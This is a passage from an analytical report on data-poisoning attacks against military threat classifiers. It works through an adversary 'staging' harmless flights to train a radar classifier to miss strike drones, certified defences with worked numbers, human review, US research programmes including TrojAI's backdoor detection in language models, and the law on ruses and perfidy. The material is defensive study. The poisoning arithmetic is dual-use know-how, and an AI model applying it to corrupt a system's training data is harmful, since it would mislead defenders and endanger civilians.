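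1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of 100 groups. The rule uses only the example itself, so adding other examples cannot change where it goes.
2. Engineers train one model on each group.
3. All 100 models judge a new object, and the majority decides.

Suppose 80 models vote "hostile" and 20 vote "harmless". Each added example goes to one group, so it can change at most one vote. Changing 29 votes still leaves a 51 to 49 majority for "hostile", while changing 30 gives a tie. Fewer than 30 added examples therefore cannot change the result, whatever they contain. If the defender resolves ties as "hostile", the guarantee covers 30 as well.

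In general, the certified number is half the gap between the top two answers, rounded down, with one vote subtracted from the gap first if a tie would go against the winner. It can never exceed half the number of models. More models therefore allow a larger guarantee, but each has less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on standard image collections:

| Images | Training images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Added or removed images that half the test set withstands |
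|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 56% | 4 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 56% | 5 |

The last column is the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50%, where half of the test images are both correctly classified and guaranteed to stay that way. Digits are easy enough to classify that 3,000 models, each trained on about 20 images and right only half the time, were still accurate together. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers an attack of nine images on a training set of 50,000, or less than 0.02%. The paper reports much larger numbers for false labels, such as 392 on CIFAR-10, but those assume that the attacker adds no examples, so they do not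 apply to staged flights.

Such guarantees are too small for a coastal radar with few records. If the defender split the 100 records in the counting example among 100 models, each would learn from a single aircraft, and 70 of them would vote "harmless" before any attack. With five models, each trained on 20 records of which six are hostile, all five raise an alarm, but the guarantee covers only two added aircraft, while a single count over all 100 records withstands 200.

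The certificate covers only two staged aircraft because it assumes that one added example can reverse a model completely. Each of the five models would actually need 41 staged aircraft to change its answer, and the adversary would have to change three models, which takes 123 aircraft. A certificate that accounted for this would cover 122.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, apply this idea to false labels. They calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change in each group, then find the fewest changes that would reverse the vote. On CIFAR-10, ten models certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more false labels, in the median case, than 1,000 models with the older certificate. They still describe partition methods as the state of the art against general poisoning, which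 includes added examples. Nobody appears to have applied their improvement to added examples yet.

Other recent work improves the guarantee or reduces its cost:

- *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each example in several models according to a fixed plan.
- *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) needs no splitting. It treats ordinary training as a mathematical optimisation problem and determines exactly whether any permitted attack could succeed. Such calculations can be very slow. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that an earlier exact method for false labels could handle only a few hundred training examples.
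- *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends partition certificates to language models. It also gives a collective certificate, which assumes that the attacker has one budget for all test inputs instead of a fresh one for each. That is realistic for staging, but it may not help much, because the strike aircraft resemble one another and the same flights would affect them all.
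- *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) deals with scarce data. Splitting one collection of linked documents among 100 models reduced accuracy to just over 20%. Letting the models learn from their own and each other's predictions generally restored it to between 70% and 80% in the tests with false labels. Those predictions are pseudo-labels, however, and staged aircraft can corrupt them.

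There may be a limit to how much poisoning any method can withstand. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get an answer right, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N ÷ n poisoned ones. Partition methods come within a constant factor of that limit if they use the most data-efficient learner. If a network needs 20 recordings to recognise a type of aircraft and the defender has 100, the defender can tolerate about five poisoned recordings. The conjecture ignores constant factors, so five is only a rough estimate, but 200 staged flights would far exceed it.

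A defender can get stronger protection from the same proof by choosing the groups differently. The proof limits the number of votes an attacker can change to the number of models the staged data reaches, so 200 staged flights that all go to one group can change only one vote. If each radar station trained its own model and all stations voted, a campaign along one coast would affect one model, or a few. Grouping by individual airframe would confine the adversary with three aircraft to three models, as long as the defender can recognise them. The adversary could respond by staging flights near many stations or using more airframes, but either would take more resources than sending the same aircraft again. A drawback of grouping by station is that stations see different traffic, so their models may disagree even without an attack.

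### A guarantee based on time

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, group the data by date. They argue that the number of poisoned examples is often a poor measure of an attacker's effort, since adding more may take little extra work. They instead measure earliness, which is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration, which is the time between its first and last poisoned examples. Their certificate holds for any number of poisoned examples in that time.

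In the simplest version, the defender trains one new model each month on that month's data, and the latest 24 models vote. An attack that began nine months ago can have affected at most nine of them. If all 24 would otherwise vote "hostile", at least 15 still do, and the alarm sounds. An attack that began 13 months ago could have affected 13 models, enough to win the vote. The guarantee is weaker if some of the older models already vote "harmless". If four of the 15 unaffected models do, the nine affected models are enough for a 13 to 11 majority.

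Each model can also learn from several months of data, which gives it more examples but weakens the guarantee on duration. With three months of data per model, a six-month attack affects eight models instead of six.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, sorted into 41 categories. The best single model was right 54% of the time. With 24 monthly models, overall accuracy fell only slightly, and a sizeable share of the headlines were still classified correctly under any attack that began no more than 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. The effect of older data varied by category. A model trained on the latest month identified 59% of world news correctly, compared with 26% for one trained on the latest 12 months. For travel, the longer period was better, at 62% against 52%. A defender would have to find out which of these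 cases its own data resembles.

The method would make staging harder in the wartime example, where four genuine aircraft arrive each week and 30% are hostile. With 1% decay, nine staged aircraft a week stopped the alarm after 25 weeks and 227 flights. Against 24 monthly models, the adversary would have to keep up the same rate for about a year, or about 470 flights. A few monthly models would fail sooner by chance.

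In peacetime the method fails unless the defender includes the same protected recordings of hostile aircraft in every month's training data. A model trained on a month with no hostile aircraft does not learn to label anything hostile, so all 24 models would vote "harmless" without any attack. With five protected recordings and 17 genuine harmless aircraft a month, the adversary needs 29 staged flights to change one model and has to repeat this for a year or more, which a state preparing for war may have time to do.

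The proof assumes that attackers cannot set the dates of their data. This assumption suits a radar better than a website, because an object has to pass the sensor at the time it is recorded. The date must come from the sensor's clock at the time of recording, not from the day an analyst labels the recording or an ally shares it. An intruder who could change the dates could spread the poisoned data across every model.

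If the votes are recorded, investigators can use the same calculation after a missed attack to find the shortest campaign that could have caused the error. If the result is ten months, they know to search at least ten months back.

### Attackers who watch the model learn

In both of these methods, the defender trains separate models and combines their predictions by vote. Many systems instead update one model continuously, and an attacker may be able to see how it responds to one input and adjust the next. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) provide certificates for this case in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. They assume that each new data point has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker, who sees the model's exact state before choosing the point. An adversary watching whether patrols come out learns far less than that, so the guarantee is conservative in this respect.

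Their simplest example is a running average that moves a small fraction of the way towards each new point, much like the distance detector with a fixed memory. The attacker's points must lie within a fixed distance R of the true average, so an attacker who supplies 5% of the data can shift the long-run average by at most 0.05 R in expectation, and one who supplies nine of every 13 points can shift it by at most 0.69 R. Kloft and Laskov's ceiling for nine in 13 was 2.25 R, because their detector accepted points near its current average, which the attacker had already moved. A defender can therefore gain a lot by using the original detector to filter new training data. However, the system can then never adapt to ordinary traffic that has drifted outside the original limits, and the filter does little against a hostile form that is only slightly outside them.

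For classifiers, Bose and colleagues bound the average damage that poisoning can do over the long run. They tested simple linear classifiers that learn from a stream of images to separate two classes, such as the digits 1 and 7, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. None of the three kinds of attack they tried exceeded this bound. They also chose how strongly the classifier should resist change by balancing the bound against ordinary accuracy on other pairs of digits.

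Bose and colleagues' results cover averages and linear classifiers, leaving deep networks for later work. A limit on long-run average damage is also a weak guarantee for a defender who needs the classifier to work on one particular day. The vote of monthly models is better here because its guarantee applies to each decision and holds for any data an attacker adds during the covered period, so an attacker can't weaken it by adapting.

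### Stable answers and correct answers

A certificate guarantees that the poisoned system gives the same answer the clean system would have given. If the clean system would have called the strike aircraft harmless, the certificate guarantees that wrong answer. Similarly, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee covers hidden triggers only if the trigger would not have fooled a model trained on clean data. A defender should therefore calculate certificates for recordings of known weapons and check that the guaranteed answer is "hostile".

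The guarantee is of little use if the harmless and hostile forms produce the same measurements, because the models then cast the same votes for both. An 80 to 20 vote for "hostile" keeps the alarm on for the armed drone and for every survey drone with the same airframe, and the certificate protects the false alarms as strongly as the correct one.

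## Other sensors, identification, human review and testing

When an armed drone and a survey drone give the same readings, the defender needs new information. The most useful information is hard for an adversary to fake, such as the payload's weight or the owner's identity.

### A sensor that measures a real difference

A second sensor helps only if harmless and hostile drones tend to give different readings on it. Take the counting example again, with 30 hostile and 70 harmless records and an alert threshold of 0.10. Suppose the defender adds a thermal camera. A drone that carries explosives has to work its motors harder, so the camera reports hot motors for 90% of hostile drones and 10% of harmless ones (these numbers are invented). The defender could instead buy a second radar, which reports "small" for 90% of both. The classifier then keeps a separate count for each reading:

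| Reading from the second sensor | Hostile drones that give it | Harmless drones that give it | Estimate before staging | Estimate after 201 staged flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar: small | 90% | 90% | 0.30 | just under 0.10 |
| Camera: motors hot | 90% | 10% | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Camera: motors cool | 10% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The second radar makes no difference. With the camera, the alarm still sounds for nine in ten hostile drones, and the adversary would need about 2,360 staged flights to stop it, because most staged drones have cool motors and are not included in the "hot" count. The camera also cuts false alarms, since only seven of the original 70 harmless drones ran hot. But the system then misses the one in ten hostile drones whose motors stay cool, whether or not the adversary stages flights.

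An adversary can respond by loading the staged drones with ballast. If 90% of them then run hot, about 260 flights are enough. But the owner of a survey drone will have trouble explaining the ballast to an inspector.

### Identifying friends

Modern IFF systems use encryption. The interrogator sends a different challenge each time, and the aircraft's transponder combines it with a secret key to compute the reply. An adversary cannot reuse a recorded reply, because the next challenge has a different correct reply. Staged flights therefore cannot be identified as friendly if the defender requires a correct reply.

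Silence is much weaker evidence. Civil aircraft have no military key, and a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder or the wrong code. In the opening example, 98% of enemy aircraft and 95% of non-aligned ones failed to reply, so silence multiplies the odds of "enemy" against "non-aligned" by only 1.03. Treating silence as proof can be fatal. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. British investigators found that the battery had mistaken the jet for an incoming missile and that the jet's IFF had probably failed.

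The defender could offer honest civil operators a similar way to identify themselves, such as a signed radio message tied to a flight plan. If 60 of the 70 harmless records come from operators who do this, and the defender counts them separately, 30 hostile and 10 harmless records remain. Stopping the alarm then takes 261 staged flights instead of 201, which is a small gain. The larger benefit is that the crew no longer has to respond to most of the honest traffic and has time to inspect the rest.

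### Inspecting a random sample

Inspections that follow alarms stop when the alarms stop, which is when the defender most needs them. A random sample avoids this. If the defender inspects a share r of all aircraft of a given kind, and an inspection of a staged aircraft exposes its sender with probability d, the chance of discovery within n staged flights is

1 − (1 − r × d)ⁿ

The table uses the two campaign lengths from the counting example, 110 flights with 1% decay and 201 with no forgetting:

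| Share inspected | Chance that an inspection exposes the sender | Discovery within 110 flights | Discovery within 201 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 5% | 10% | 42% | 63% |
| 1% | 50% | 42% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 18% |

Inspecting 5% of 13 aircraft a week means one inspection about every 11 days. Recognizing a staged drone is harder than inspecting at that rate, because the drone is harmless and an inspector who looks only for explosives will confirm the label that the adversary wants. The inspector also has to find out who owns the drone, where it took off and whether it has fittings for a payload it is not carrying.

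The formula also assumes that inspections are independent. If the adversary flies the same three aircraft under one cover story, a story that survives the first inspection will probably survive the next ten. If there is a 50% chance that the story would survive every inspection, the chance of discovery never exceeds 50%, however many flights the defender inspects.

Randomly inspecting a 5% sample would catch about one strike aircraft in 20, which is too few to stop the strike. Inspection is useful instead for exposing the poisoning campaign beforehand.

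### What human review adds

A person can ask why an aircraft came, but a classifier that uses only speed, height and reflection cannot. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, gives an example of this kind of reasoning. Software flags a group of armoured vehicles whose spacing suits neither attack nor defence. Soldiers propose that the formation is a feint or protecting something valuable nearby, then look for signals and supply vehicles that would support one explanation or the other.

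An analyst could test a new survey company in the same way. A genuine company should have a customer and a use for its data, and its routes should make sense for the area it claims to be mapping. In Pfaff's example, however, the software flagged the anomaly. A classifier that has learned from staged flights does not flag similar ones, so the defender needs another way to choose which flights to check, such as the weekly count alarm or the random sample.

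People are also good at spotting some tricks that fool machines. In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks wrote that computed noise can make software classify a turtle as a rifle but does not fool a person. Staging mostly removes this advantage, because a drone that looks harmless to the classifier may look harmless to a person too. Danks also warned that surveillance can produce more data than people can check. Some systems process data on the sensor and may not keep the original image, which would leave a reviewer with little except the label.

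Operators' trust in the classifier is a further problem. Pfaff notes that an operator can check a classifier's report of a tank against the sensor data, so trust can rest on past performance, but warns that this kind of trust can also make the weaknesses of human judgement worse. Staging exploits this trust, because every harmless visit adds another correct "neutral" to the classifier's record.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways about US military AI, describes several ways reliance can grow. Operators trust the output and verify it less, especially under time pressure and when the system merges several steps of analysis into one recommendation. They accept answers that match what they already expected. Over time they may lose the skill to make the assessment themselves. The memo's account is plausible, but it does not measure how often any of this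 happens, so it cannot be used to estimate the effect on an air defence crew.

The share of tracks that a crew checks limits how many misclassified hostile drones it can catch. Suppose a crew would recognise 60% of hostile drones from the raw data. If it checks the raw data for only one in five of the tracks that the classifier calls neutral, it catches 12% of the hostile drones among them.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that a person carefully review every target the AI generates, at each stage. This protects people whom the system wrongly selects, but it would not catch a staged strike, because the system never proposes the strike aircraft as a target. The defender also has to review a sample of what the system dismissed. Analysts should label that sample before they see the classifier's answers, so the defender can measure how often the analysts and the classifier disagree and whether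 that rate changes after an update. At least some analysts should come from elsewhere, since a local crew can get used to harmless visits, as observers did in 1942 and 1973.

### What the American test programmes examined

Three US research programmes have studied attacks on AI that bear on military use. None has published a test of truthful but staged data.

DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, ran a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to develop defences that work against broad categories of attack, since most existing ones stopped only particular attacks. DARPA's *GARD* page describes the problem mainly as one of evasion and gives no figures for how well the defences worked. The programme produced a public test platform called Armory, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, and a collection of images for testing printed patches against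 object detectors. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of its tools.

TrojAI, a programme of the intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA, looked for hidden triggers in finished models. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians but treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian, so that, as with staging, a threat is classed as harmless. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to find such triggers. Checking a model's weights for statistical oddities is fast but works less well on large models. Working backwards from the model to reconstruct the trigger takes more computing but was arguably more successful.

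The detectors were less dependable when a trigger worked only some of the time. The researchers scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On question-answering models with weak triggers, the median score fell by less than 0.05. The four best detectors had all been perfect in the official test, but on a set of only 12 language models with weaker triggers, their scores varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. The teams also could not be sure of completely removing a trigger they had found.

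TrojAI's initial scope did not include searching for poisoned examples in training data, although there was some limited work on it. The most relevant finding for staging is that clean models can develop what Reese and colleagues call "natural Trojans". A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may come to rely on the grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut as if someone had planted it. A classifier that has learned "small and slow means harmless" from staged flights has a similar fault, and examining the model alone may not show whether anyone caused it on purpose. Reese and colleagues also call for research on defences for systems that keep learning in use.

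DARPA's newer programme, SABER, comes closest to the attack described here. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations of attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model. SABER is a 24-month effort to build a red team (a group that plays the adversary) and have it attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones in realistic exercises. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model, when an adversary can also manipulate the sensors, the data pipeline and the operating environment.

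Bastian's (2025) briefing slides, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, list eight points of attack. One is manipulating the environment to poison training data, which the slides list separately from breaking into a database to poison it. Staged flights fit the first description. When a prospective contractor asked whether the defending team would definitely retrain on such data, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) answered that there were "no guarantees necessarily", but that the programme would test poisoned data pipelines. Red teams must also consider several sensors at once, which makes the exercises more realistic than most laboratory tests.

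The scoring, however, favours quick attacks. Bastian defines the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 ÷ (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. With equal weights, a printed patch that halves the vehicle's speed, with T and C both at 0.2, scores about 3.3. A staged campaign that cuts the speed by 80% but has a T of 1 and a C of 0.5 scores about 1.8. Each exercise also lasts nine months, which leaves little time for a slow campaign followed by retraining. The exercises measure vehicle speed and mission success, so even a successful poisoning test would not directly show how a threat classifier behaves.

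No results from SABER appear to be public yet. DARPA's *SABER* page says the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". Improving the defending systems is outside the programme's scope, but the red team will share its findings with the systems' developers.

### Guidance and requirements

In May 2025 American security agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance called *AI Data Security*. It covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift. It advises tracking where data came from and using digital signatures to detect tampering. Staged data would pass these checks because it comes unaltered from the defender's own radar. The advice to monitor drift is more useful against such data.

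The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, would not cover many threat classifiers. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, it covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not systems that only analyse intelligence or recommend targets. They say this exclusion rests on a flawed presumption that such systems preserve human judgement. They add that section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, and they want more testing in the meantime.

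Kapusta and colleagues propose a stricter approach, in which an AI system stays approved only while someone keeps checking it. A system that learns after deployment would need monitoring, periodic re-testing and careful version control. They also warn that separate reviews can each pass a system that is unsafe as a whole. For example, a security team may test the software without considering deceptive sensor input, while a safety board checks only the machinery. Staging could go unnoticed in the same way if one office checks labels, another checks signatures and nobody compares the new classifier with the old one. The proposal is not binding, and it does not deal separately with truthful but staged data.

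### The danger of over-correcting

After a staged strike, a defender is likely to distrust everything that looks like the strike aircraft. Lowering the alert threshold from 0.10 to 0.01 may produce up to 99 false alarms for each hostile aircraft, instead of up to nine. That many false alarms would be tolerable if each one sent out a patrol, but not if it launched a missile.

The defender can avoid this by setting separate thresholds for inspecting and for firing. The earlier arithmetic treated a miss as nine times as bad as a wasted patrol, which gave the alert threshold of 0.10. If shooting down a civil aircraft is 50 times as bad as a wasted patrol, the same formula gives a firing threshold of 50 ÷ (50 + 9), or about 0.85. Between 0.10 and 0.85, the crew should look more closely if there is time. After a strike, the defender can lower the inspection threshold without changing the firing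 threshold.

An adversary may want the defender to overreact. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a study of the law on deceiving military AI, Kwik (2024) imagines someone at a market handing out bags with a pattern that makes a defensive gun turret fire on villagers. The public reaction could turn local people against the turret's owner and force the owner to withdraw a whole fleet of otherwise working systems. Staging can achieve the same result more slowly. The adversary strikes once with a drone that looks civilian, then waits for a frightened crew to shoot down a real civilian one. Even if nobody dies, a defender who stops trusting the classifier may switch it off, which also helps the adversary.

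### Ruses, perfidy and responsibility

The law of armed conflict permits ruses of war such as camouflage, decoys and false information. Kwik argues that most measures against an enemy's AI belong in this category. The harder question is who carries the duties of an attacker, which are to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid excessive civilian harm and to take precautions. Normally they stay with the side that operates the weapon, as they would if a trick caused its bomb to miss. Kwik proposes that they pass to the side that deceives the AI when it intends violent harm or can reasonably foresee it:

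| What the deceiver makes the enemy's AI do | Does this count as the deceiver's attack? |
|---|---|
| Fire on the enemy's own forces | Yes |
| Fire on civilians, as the purpose | Yes, and it is unlawful |
| Waste its shots on anything else | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make errors of any kind | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Overlook the deceiver's forces | Usually not |

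Under the *Oslo Manual*, a statement of the law by a group of experts, a party does not take on an attacker's duties merely because it foresees that its interference will make a weapon indiscriminate. Kwik thinks the party should, because the weapon's operator often cannot detect the deception in time to protect anyone.

Staging belongs in the last row, since it makes a system less likely to fire. Kwik acknowledges a broader view, under which seriously damaging an enemy's military capacity is itself an attack, but notes that the extra duties would be easy to meet because the risk to civilians is low. The strike that follows the staging is an attack on any view. Poisoning in general is less likely than other methods to count as an attack, because so much time passes before it takes effect that the poisoner may not be able to foresee the result. An adversary who stages flights to get civilians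 shot would find it harder to use this defence, since the harm is then the purpose.

The main legal limit on staging is the rule against perfidy. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming a status that the law protects, such as that of a civilian. Whether a machine can be the victim of perfidy is unsettled. One could treat the system as an extension of its operator's will, so that fooling it counts as fooling the operator. Kwik prefers to read the rule as applying to human beings, because a machine only executes its program. The case for perfidy is stronger if a human operator calls off a shot because they believe the target is protected. Intent is also easier to prove if the deceiver aimed for the label "civilian" rather than any label other than "soldier".

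For the coastal radar, this suggests that much depends on how the adversary disguises the strike aircraft. Using an unmarked armed drone that a classifier labels "neutral" because it is small and slow is close to camouflage. NATO's label "neutral" does not by itself give an object legal protection. If the same drone carries a survey company's markings or sends a false civil identity, and the crew lets it through for that reason, an attack that kills someone is much more likely to be perfidy. Hiring civilians to fly the staged aircraft during a war would create a different problem. Kwik doubts that making an AI detect imaginary civilians counts as using human shields, because it endangers nobody, but real pilots would be in danger.

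The defender must also keep monitoring its systems and step in when they endanger civilians, although Kwik would hold it responsible only for deceptions it could foresee and identify. A defender that recklessly approved a model built on unsafe data would be easier to blame than one that a sophisticated adversary fooled despite reasonable care. An enemy's violation does not release the defender from its own obligations, so a crew that has just lost a ship to a drone disguised as a survey aircraft must still take feasible steps to check the next apparent survey aircraft before firing.
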